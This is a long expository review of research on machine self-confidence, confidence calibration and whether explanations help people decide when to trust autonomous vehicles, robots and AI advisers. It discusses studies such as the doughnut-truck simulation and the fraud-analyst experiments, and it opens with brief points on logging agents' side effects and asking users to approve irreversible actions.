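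A record of side effects is more useful than a full record of the agent's activity for finding actions the task did not require. The computer can log every file the agent changed, every message it sent and every payment it made, without relying on the agent's description. This list is usually much shorter than the full record, and a user can compare it with what the task required. A payment during a task that involved no purchases is suspicious whatever reason the agent gives.

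The software should stop and ask the user before taking an action that nobody can undo, since a log would come too late to prevent it. The request should state the exact action and its effect, such as the amount and recipient of a payment, because the user can check these facts in a few seconds. Requests should also be rare, as someone who has approved 50 harmless ones in an afternoon is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

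## Can a system tell its user when not to trust it?

Explanations leave users to judge whether an output is reliable. A system that assesses itself estimates how likely it is to succeed or states where it may fail. A convoy supervisor with ten seconds to decide at a junction can act on "30 per cent chance of reaching the exit" without following the planner's reasoning. But this estimate comes from the system whose reliability is in question, so the supervisor needs to know how well earlier estimates matched the results.

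### What a confidence figure is worth

Suppose a vehicle reports 90 per cent confidence that it will succeed before each of 200 missions, and completes 150 of them. Its success rate is 75 per cent, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The same success rate over only 20 missions would be weaker evidence, because a perfectly calibrated vehicle that reported 90 per cent before each one would still complete 15 or fewer about 4 per cent of the time.

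Good calibration does not by itself make a confidence figure useful. Each of the vehicles below completes 150 of 200 missions:

| Vehicle | Confidence reported | Missions completed | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90% before all 200 | 150 | 0.21 |
| B | 75% before all 200 | 150 | 0.19 |
| C | 90% before 150, 30% before 50 | 135 of the 150, 15 of the 50 | 0.12 |

*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Brier score as a way to check a system's confidence. The score is the average of (stated probability − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Vehicle B is perfectly calibrated, but its reports never help the supervisor choose between missions. Vehicle C is calibrated too, and a supervisor who cancels its 50 doubtful missions avoids 35 of the vehicle's 50 failures but also loses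 15 successes.

An average can also hide bad calibration in unusual conditions. A vehicle might always report a 90 per cent chance of success, then complete 171 of 180 missions in clear weather and 9 of 20 in snow. Its overall success rate is exactly 90 per cent, but in snow its estimate is 45 percentage points too high. This could happen if the software calculates the chance of success from sensor error rates that engineers measured in clear weather. If the army then moves the vehicle to a snowy region, its record of good calibration will no longer apply.

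A supervisor who will accept only a 99.9 per cent chance of success would need results from thousands of missions to check whether the vehicle is right when it reports that chance. Rare failures may not show up even in a long run of missions.

### The five parts of machine self-confidence

Hutchins and colleagues introduced "machine self-confidence" for displays that warn operators about gaps in a system's abilities. Designers had to set the values by hand. Aitken later proposed that a planning system calculate its own confidence from five parts, which Israelsen and Ahmed list in their survey. Applied to the convoy, they are:

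| Part | What the vehicle assesses |
| --- | --- |
| Model validity | Whether its model of the roads, sensors and pursuer fits the present situation |
| Expected outcome | Whether the likely results of its plan are good enough |
| Solver quality | Whether its planner has found a good plan |
| Interpretation of commands | Whether it has turned the supervisor's instructions into the right goal |
| Past performance | How it did on earlier missions |

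At the time of the survey, researchers had worked out only expected outcome and solver quality in numbers. To calculate the expected outcome, the vehicle simulates its mission many times and gives each run a score z. The evaluator sets z*, the lowest acceptable score. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

U = average of max(z − z*, 0)

L = average of max(z* − z, 0)

confidence = (U − L) / (U + L)

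U measures how far the runs exceed the standard, and L measures how far they fall short. Confidence ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the standard. Suppose 80 per cent of runs beat the standard by 10 points and 20 per cent miss it by 30. Then U is 8 and L is 6, so confidence is 2/14, or about 0.14. If the runs that missed did so by only 5 points, L would be 1 and confidence would rise to 0.78, although the chance of success would still be 80 per cent.

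Including the size of gains and losses makes sense when failures differ in severity, but it also makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose one plan has a 90 per cent chance of gaining 10 points and a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, while another has a 99 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 110. Both score 0.8, so a supervisor who sees only the score cannot tell a fairly common small loss from a rare large one. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest variants of the formula that would reduce it.

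*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) formally defines a separate measure, solver quality, and tests it in simulation. In the later paper's version, the vehicle compares the scores its planner is likely to achieve with those of a trusted planner. Running the trusted planner before every mission may take too long, so a separate program learns from sample tasks to predict how well that planner would do. The comparison depends on the trusted planner being good and the sample tasks resembling the new task.

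One of their simulations shows why a supervisor needs to see both expected outcome and solver quality. A delivery truck had to carry doughnuts across a road network while avoiding a motorcycle gang. On a network with several escape routes, the truck's expected-outcome score was −1 because its planner had not finished working out a good policy. The score correctly predicted failure, but a dispatcher who saw only that score might blame the roads and cancel the delivery, when the planner just needed more computing time. A low solver-quality score would have shown the dispatcher that the problem was the planner.

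How well a system interprets commands is harder to assess. Israelsen and colleagues divide this into two questions, whether the system's model includes everything relevant to the user's goals and whether it ranks outcomes as the user would. They know of no technique for measuring the first. If the convoy vehicle's model doesn't represent pedestrians, for example, it has no basis for reporting low confidence in a route through a crowded market.

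### Testing confidence reports on supervisors

Israelsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which 255 people recruited online supervised the doughnut truck. For each delivery, they saw a map and decided whether to approve or cancel the run. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a lot for approving runs that ended in capture, and lost a little for cancelling. People who received reports on both expected outcome and solver quality completed significantly more deliveries on average than those who received one report or none. Their stated trust was only slightly higher, as one would hope if the reports helped people tell good runs from bad ones.

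Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested expected-outcome reports on 155 people. Each participant guided a simulated robot across a partly hidden grid, where entering a crater would end the mission. They could steer by hand, at a small cost to their bonus, or let the robot drive. Before some missions, the robot reported its confidence in words, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received reports based on 100 simulated runs, while others received reports that the software picked at random.

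Missions failed significantly less often with accurate reports than with no reports. People also steered more when confidence was low and left more of the driving to the robot when it was high. Their stated trust did not rise significantly. Conlon and colleagues call the reduction in failures moderate and report a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). However, their test statistic gives a V of about 0.15. The test also treats missions as independent, although each person completed several.

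The result for random reports is more worrying, because people tended to follow reports whether or not they were accurate. The benefit therefore depended on the robot's calibration rather than on people's ability to spot a bad report. An overconfident robot could lead people to stop steering when they should continue.

The wording could also mislead people. Conlon and colleagues told participants that "fair" confidence meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. But the label covers scores from −0.25 to 0.25, including the earlier example's score of 0.14, which came with an 80 per cent chance of success. Replacing words with percentages might not be enough, because people do not take probabilities at face value. Israelsen and colleagues cite Tversky and Kahneman's finding that people give too much weight to the chance of extreme outcomes and weigh losses more heavily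 than gains.

There is less independent evidence from human supervisors than the number of papers suggests. Israelsen and colleagues cite two further studies with similar findings. One reports the same 155-person experiment, as the project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* shows. The other is a demonstration in which the paper's first author was the only supervisor.

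### Updating confidence during a mission

*Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) provides that demonstration and adds a working version of model validity. A confidence report made before departure becomes outdated if debris falls across the road, so the researchers had their robot compare what it observed with what its model had predicted.

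A "surprise index" measures how well the model's predictions match what happens. It is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the observed one. Suppose the model predicts that the robot will be 100 metres along a road by now, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the robot is at 95 metres, the index is about 0.62, and nothing seems wrong. If it is at 70 metres, the index is about 0.003, so the model has probably missed something. When the index falls below a threshold, the robot simulates the rest of the mission again and reports its new confidence.

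In simulated tests, the robot began with high confidence of reaching its goal within 60 seconds. Its confidence fell at about 20 seconds, when it met an area that slowed it down, and reached almost zero at about 40 seconds, when it found a wall across its path. With the threshold set to zero, it never repeated the simulation, so its display would have kept showing the original confidence even when the robot was in front of the wall.

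The surprise check took about 0.003 seconds, but each new set of simulations took 46 seconds on average. The researchers did not count this time towards the 60-second limit. A supervisor could still use the surprise check as an early warning to stop the vehicle while the slower calculation ran. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people worked with a live robot that updated its confidence, but reports no results.

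### Confidence compared with explanation

In a well-known early comparison from 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy asked participants to predict, with a model's help, whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When participants could see the model's confidence, they followed the model more when its confidence was high. Explaining how each feature contributed to the prediction did not have this effect. But showing confidence did not make participants' final answers more accurate. A warning that the model may be wrong helps only if the person knows something the model does not.

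Language models can also state their confidence as a number, but users may have no way to tell what it represents. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. One clue described a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the correct answer was Christ.

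In one part of the game, each team gave its own answer, saw two agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Decisions based on the agents' confidence were right 52.3 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The agents came from different developers, so their confidence scores were not comparable. On a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent chose carbon with 93 per cent confidence, while another correctly chose nitrogen with 87 per cent.

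Explanations that cited specific clues from the question did better, helping players abandon wrong answers 12 per cent more often. The best signs that an answer was right were coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question, but players responded more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question's. Citing evidence was the only leading feature that both predicted a right answer and persuaded people.

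This does not show that explanations are better than confidence in general. The confidence scores were poorly calibrated, and the helpful explanations gave players something to check. Gor and colleagues also did not randomly assign what players saw, and agents may have given better explanations on easier questions. Players cited confidence in only 2.2 per cent of decisions to revise an answer and explanations in 4.4 per cent, so both findings may rest on few cases. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best models of late 2026 may be better calibrated.

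Players relied much more on whether the two agents agreed, which they cited in 54.8 per cent of decisions. Agreement can work as a rough confidence signal, but it misled players when an agent agreed with their mistake. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5 per cent of the time. Two agents may also agree because they are built on the same language model and share its errors.

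The tournaments also tested delegation without review. Agents could answer some questions on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points, so teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game. Teams had no performance figures at first and had to judge the agents by their record. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have with the agents left on, and they achieved 79 per cent of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came too late, often after the agent had lost the team points. A calibrated warning would have been most useful in the early rounds, before the players had seen enough mistakes to judge the agents.

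Some designs combine confidence with explanation. In an experiment with 196 people, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, compared accuracy figures alone with accuracy figures plus a visual explanation, for models that recognised handwritten digits. The explanation was a map of the whole dataset that showed where a model was uncertain, with examples of digits it was certain or uncertain about. Two models had the same accuracy, but one marked badly written digits as uncertain, as it should, and the other did the opposite.

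This design lets users test a system's self-assessment, because anyone can see whether a digit is hard to read. A user who looked only at the amount of uncertainty might choose the model that reported less, even if that model was overconfident. The test would be harder with the convoy, since a supervisor cannot tell from a sensor reading whether it should have made the vehicle uncertain. The experiment is also about choosing between models, which is easier than deciding when to overrule one.

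### Telling users about known limitations

Developers can also tell users about a system's weaknesses before they use it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 418 people in the UK. Participants saw 15 images of skin lesions, each with a model's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma. They also saw a heat map and a reliability score, which measured how closely the image resembled the model's training data. In one type of case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11, a sign that the image was unlike those the model was trained on.

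Everyone saw the same kinds of information during the task, and only the introduction varied. One group saw no example predictions. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both. The last group saw both kinds and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the model's output, even though the lesion was the same.

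For each image, participants rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. Ventura and colleagues measured how far these ratings and estimates were from six benchmarks, most of them based on how well the model had done on the cases each person saw. Compared with showing no examples, disclosing the limitations made a significant difference on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. It made no reliable difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire. Examples without the warning had little effect, and people's trust did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 images.

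The set of images a person saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, while the introduction added about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues infer that people noticed how well the model was performing. They may be partly right, but the comparison exaggerates how much people noticed. Someone who rated every image at 70 would seem well calibrated on a set where the model was right 70 per cent of the time and badly calibrated on one where it was right half the time, without noticing any difference. The image set explained only 6.4 per cent of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

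The same problem limits what the experiment shows about disclosure. An average rating close to the model's accuracy does not mean that people trusted its right predictions more than its wrong ones. Participants also made no medical decisions, so the experiment did not measure reliance.

The warning about small distortions was true, but people could not tell from it which of the 15 predictions to doubt. A more specific warning, such as "unreliable on blurred photographs", would let users check each case for the problem, as with the warning about the camera network's reliance on headlights.

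### What a system cannot know about itself

A developer can disclose only known weaknesses, and a system's own calculations have a similar limit. Israelsen and colleagues write that an agent can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. In one of their examples, high fuel prices lead the motorcycle gang to stop chasing trucks and wait in ambush where escape is difficult. If the truck's model includes only chases, its simulations will contain no ambushes, and the truck could report high confidence on the most dangerous road.

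Comparing predictions with observations might not help in time, because the truck's speed and position could match the model perfectly until it reached the ambush. The scouting robot's confidence fell when it should have because data from its microphone conflicted with data from its faulty camera, but the truck has no second source of information about the gang's new strategy.

Adding another layer of self-assessment can catch some mistakes. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, use one program to estimate whether a robot will succeed and a second to judge whether that estimate is correct. The second program could learn, for instance, that the first is often wrong on steep ground. But it too is likely to be unreliable in conditions unlike any its designers considered.

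Information from outside the system is more likely to reveal what its model leaves out. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the truck could learn about ambushes from other trucks' deliveries, which would count as past performance. They offer no finished method for turning such experience into a confidence score. Even without one, a supervisor could log each reported confidence, the conditions and the result, and might find that a vehicle reporting 90 per cent confidence succeeds less than half the time in snow.

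## How strong is the evidence that explanations justify trust?

There are thousands of papers on how to produce explanations, but far fewer researchers have tested whether explanations help the people who receive them. Many of those tests leave out comparisons needed to show that users' trust is justified.

### Four groups of researchers

In the 2017 survey, Israelsen divides researchers into four groups using two questions. Did they use a model of human trust and collect data from users? And did they design an assurance on purpose? The convoy can illustrate each combination:

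| | Measured users' trust | Did not measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed an assurance | Display the vehicle's chance of success and record how supervisors respond | Write a program that explains each turn and assume that supervisors will benefit |
| Designed no assurance | Record how supervisors' trust changes as the vehicle becomes less reliable | Make the planner safer without considering how supervisors will see it |

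Most researchers who measured trust studied properties that systems already had, such as reliability. Most who designed assurances, including the developers of explanation methods, collected no data from users. As a result, few researchers tested how explanations affect users' trust.

### How many explanations get tested on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to measure how many papers on explainable AI test their methods on people. With a professional librarian, they found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in the Scopus database. A second search kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people scored each of these papers, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the other 237 tested the proposed method on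 people. That is 54 per cent of those 237, but only 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

The figure of 0.7 per cent is almost certainly too low. To pass the second search, a paper needed a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would miss an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 300 participants". In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Study finds explainable AI often isn't tested on humans*, Nora Smith, one of the researchers, says part of the difficulty is that a search others can repeat has to work in one go, while someone searching informally can keep trying new terms.

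Other counts of user studies are higher. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 77 per cent proposed new methods and 11 per cent, or about 68 papers, included user studies. That is more than half of Suh and colleagues' total for the whole field over a decade. The language model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88 per cent of 25 checks, so this figure is approximate too. Suh and colleagues also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers, one in five of which reported an evaluation with users.

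Suh and colleagues point out that even if the true number were ten times their count, it would be only 7 per cent. The other counts suggest 10 to 20 per cent, at least at leading conferences, which still supports the main conclusion that most researchers who propose explanation methods do not test them on people.

In 2017, Tim Miller and colleagues found no user tests in 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) identified 97 core papers that evaluated explanations with people, and *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607. These reviews used different selection rules, so their counts don't give a growth rate. Still, research that both designs explanations and tests them on users is no longer rare in absolute terms, and the quality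 of the tests is now the bigger problem.

Some of the 128 tests that Suh and colleagues counted were very weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part. Some researchers only asked participants whether a method was explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones that contained grammatical or logical errors.

### What the user studies leave out

Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 papers had shortcomings such as no baseline, no placebo explanations, or test users and tasks unlike the real ones. Each of these can make an explanation look more useful than it is.

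Unless a study also tests the model's advice without an explanation, researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that comes from the advice. In one experiment by Lundberg and colleagues, five anaesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels, with and without a system that gave both a risk score and an explanation. They did better with the system, but the experiment did not test the score alone, so it cannot show whether the explanation helped.

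In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. Advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations. If people's accuracy on a task typically varies by 10 percentage points, these gains would be about 5 points and 1 point.

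Even the smaller gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The added benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies with a high risk and 0.05 in those with a low risk, and the 0.05 was not significantly different from zero. The analysis covers only accuracy, so it cannot show whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

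A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but contains no useful information, such as "the vehicle turned left because its planner selected the left turn". *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation that isn't obviously false will satisfy people more than none, so researchers should compare new explanations with placebos to test whether their content helps. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment that makes this comparison, about the best age to start claiming US Social Security. Some people receive no explanation, some a placebo and some an explanation they can act on, and the researchers measure both satisfaction and performance.

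Instead of testing explanations on real decisions, researchers often ask people to predict a model's output, because this is easy to score and seems to measure understanding. But in the apartment-price experiments, the people who were best at predicting a model still missed its mistakes. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared such tests with a real decision task. Neither how well people predicted the system's output with an explanation nor what they thought of the explanation indicated how much it would help them make decisions. A designer who relied on either measure could therefore choose the less useful of two explanations.

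Studies often use students and online workers in place of experts, and how much this matters depends on the question being studied. Israelsen describes an experiment by Riley in which 30 students and 34 professional pilots used an automated aid whose reliability varied. The pilots used the aid more than the students did, but both groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. Results from students alone would therefore have predicted the pilots' reaction to a change fairly well but underestimated how much they used the aid overall.

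Explanations can fail even when users are experts. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. When a biased system gave them advice with explanations, their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

Many of the experiments also last a single session. Such short experiments could overestimate the benefit of explanations, since people may study an explanation because it is new and ignore it a week later. They could also underestimate the benefit, since people may need weeks to learn which explanations indicate a problem.

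Most tested explanations are also the same for every user, and people cannot question them. According to Afroogh and colleagues, Hoffman reviewed 34 systems that produced explanations and ranked seven kinds, from basic surface features to explanations that adapt as the user interacts with them. Adaptive explanations helped people most in making sense of a system, but designers used them least. The disappointing averages therefore mostly describe fixed explanations and are weaker evidence against adaptive ones. An explanation that helps people make sense of a system may not help them catch its errors, although the experiments on timing explanations to a user's trust give some reason for optimism.

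### Three fraud analysts and two different answers

Two experiments on online fraud avoid several of these problems. A large retailer used a model to score each purchase for fraud risk. It automatically approved purchases with low scores and declined those with high scores, and professional analysts reviewed most of the rest.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) gave three of these analysts real past purchases. They first saw only the purchase data, then the data and the model's score, and finally the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, another method that assigns a number to each feature. Each explanation listed the six features that most affected the score.

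The analysts were right 62 per cent of the time when they saw only the data. Adding the model's score reduced this to 51 per cent, which was no better than guessing, because the researchers had chosen a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent. Adding explanations as well raised accuracy to between 57 and 60 per cent. This improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and the analysts still did worse than with only the data.

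Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15 per cent of the purchases were fraudulent, which matched the actual rate among reviewed cases. Analysts could also pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they could at work. Two new placebo conditions showed analysts either randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

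The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of what mistakes cost. They assumed that a satisfied customer's future purchases are worth three times the present one, so a legitimate sale of value v is worth 4v to the retailer. Blocking it loses 0.8v on average, because the customer may pay another way or come back later. Missing a fraud costs 3v. The measure is therefore:

share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of blocked legitimate sales + 3 × value of missed frauds) / (4 × value of all legitimate sales)

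| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Revenue lost | Time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
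| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

Accuracy is a poor measure of analysts' performance here. An analyst who approved every purchase would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than analysts were in any of the seven conditions. If frauds and legitimate sales had the same average value, that analyst would also lose about 13 per cent of the revenue, more than analysts lost in any condition. LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss of revenue, although no explanation condition differed significantly from the score alone on either measure.

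Analysts decided faster with the score, mainly because they passed fewer cases to senior colleagues. The times include ten minutes for each case passed on, so the drop in these cases accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Adding explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and real explanations did no better than placebos.

Yet explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24 per cent of their decisions with the score alone and 36 per cent with LIME. They rated the random and irrelevant explanations much lower, so they could tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but this made no difference to their results. Their preferences also gave no consistent guidance, since they had liked LIME least in the first experiment.

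With only three analysts and about 75 frauds per condition, the second experiment was too small to reliably detect a moderate benefit or harm. The share of frauds caught fell from 49 per cent to about 39 per cent with the real explanations, but this could be due to chance. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may explain part of the time saved with the score, though it cannot explain why they became slower when explanations appeared.

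These experiments are better evidence about fraud analysts' work than a large online test with a made-up task, but they do not show that explanations never help the analysts. In interviews, the analysts asked how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, rather than for a list of six features. They also suggested that the display should direct them to the relevant data.

### Measuring what an explanation could add

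Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model was using the same signals as the analysts, which would leave little for an explanation to add. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a way to estimate this before anyone recruits participants. They judge an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision, starting with the most that it could improve:

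Δ = R_X − R_∅

R_∅ is the average payoff from the best single choice, made every time without looking at the case. R_X is the average payoff for an ideal reasoner who makes full use of the available information, X. The difference, Δ, is the most that better use of the information could add to the average payoff.

Suppose approving a safe convoy route earns 10 points, approving an unsafe one loses 30, and cancelling earns 0. If 80 per cent of routes are safe, always approving earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average. Suppose also that an ideal reasoner could use the maps and sensor reports to recognise half of the unsafe routes without rejecting any safe ones. That reasoner would earn 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 5 points on average, so Δ is 5 − 2 = 3.

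Guo and colleagues then ask how much of this gain people already achieve without explanations. If supervisors average 4.5 points without them, explanations can add at most 0.5. Finally, an experiment measures the actual gain, which is 0.1 if supervisors average 4.6 points with explanations. A researcher who knew only that the gain was 0.1 could not tell whether the explanation was poor or the task left little room for improvement.

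Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation calculated only from a case's features and the model's output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can help real people only by making that information easier to use. This may partly explain why explanations helped so much in the scouting-robot experiment, where participants could not see the robot's sensor readings and so learned something new from the explanations. The fraud analysts, by contrast, already had the full record of each purchase.

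The method requires cases with known outcomes, agreed payoffs and a record of everything the user can see. Such a complete record is hard to get. If a doctor notices a symptom that nobody entered in the data, the calculated limit will be too low. Payoffs are also hard to set when the possible losses include a passenger's life, though Guo and colleagues suggest testing a range of payoffs when the right ones are unclear.

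### Proposals to reform or replace the field

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort on new methods and more on deciding what explanations are for. Only 11 per cent of the papers they analysed formally defined a goal for explanations. In their checklist, a paper should define its goal precisely, make claims an experiment could refute, test whether the explanation is faithful, name a real use, and evaluate the explanation with the intended users in a realistic setting.

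They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. More than half had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29 per cent cited rigorous research behind it. Forty-four per cent did not know how to check an explanation's quality, but 76 per cent said that explanations had helped at least moderately. Some of them may well be right, particularly those who used explanations to find faults in models, but satisfied users may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

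One objection is that useful explanation methods might emerge before there is a theory behind them, just as engineers built successful neural networks long before anyone could explain why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that neural networks had a clear measure of progress, because their predictions kept improving, while explanation methods have no such measure. The fraud experiments support this reply, since anyone judging by the analysts' confidence would have seen progress even though their decisions had not improved.

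Afroogh and colleagues propose replacing the effort to build users' trust through after-the-fact explanations. They argue that a faithful explanation of a large network is too complicated for users to understand, while one simple enough to understand leaves out or misrepresents what the network does.

Complete explanations face a dilemma between simplicity and accuracy, but a user often needs only a partial explanation. A counterfactual such as "without the left sensor's signal, the vehicle would not have braked" can be both simple and true.

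Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanations for users with certification by experts, who would test systems against real results. They compare this with paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. They also want systems designed around particular groups of users, a firmer scientific basis for judging what AI systems know, and technical research on the inner workings of models that isn't meant to explain the outside world.

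Testing measures a system's performance directly and is a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy it. But a supervisor at a junction also has to judge whether today's conditions resemble the tested ones. A certificate's reliability depends on the certifier's care and independence, and TRUSTe's seals show that nobody can take these for granted. Unlike a drug, a vehicle's software may also change after certification.

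### Other uses and cheaper tests

Defenders of explanation methods can reply that critics judge these methods by only one of their purposes. Engineers have used explanations to find serious faults, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on the word "Posting". Afroogh and colleagues accept this use and limit their criticism to explanations meant to build users' trust.

Explanations can also help people contest decisions. If a bank's explanation shows that it counted a debt the applicant has already repaid, the applicant can ask for a correction, whether or not they trust the model. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, stresses that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. Suh and colleagues concede that when researchers use a model to discover a pattern in nature, the work may not need broad user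 testing, because specialists can check the pattern directly.

These are good reasons not to abandon explanation methods, but each use needs its own test. Researchers can test an explanation for debugging by planting a fault and seeing whether engineers find it, and test one for appeals by seeing whether applicants identify incorrect records. Passing either test is not evidence that the same explanation would help a convoy supervisor reject a bad route.

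Another argument for tests without users is that they take less time and effort. Amarasinghe and colleagues needed 3,500 reviews by professional analysts to compare seven conditions, while researchers can check many explanation methods for faithfulness by computer, without recruiting anyone. For example, the random-weights check on heat maps can identify a doubtful method before experts spend time on it.

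Such a test is a sensible way to screen methods that claim to describe a model, but passing it doesn't show that a method will help people. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest checking whether an automatic score predicts people's performance on a particular task before using it in place of tests with people. A score that works for fraud detection might fail for route planning, so researchers would have to repeat the check for each new kind of task.

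Researchers can also test explanations with people in stages, starting with studies that need fewer resources. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a project on matching papers submitted to a conference with suitable reviewers. The researchers wanted to know whether highlighting relevant passages would help the people who make the final choice, and began with substitute tasks and users. Such tests can reveal a confusing display early. But because results on substitute tasks may not carry over to real ones, a poor result might also lead researchers to drop an explanation that experts would have found useful.
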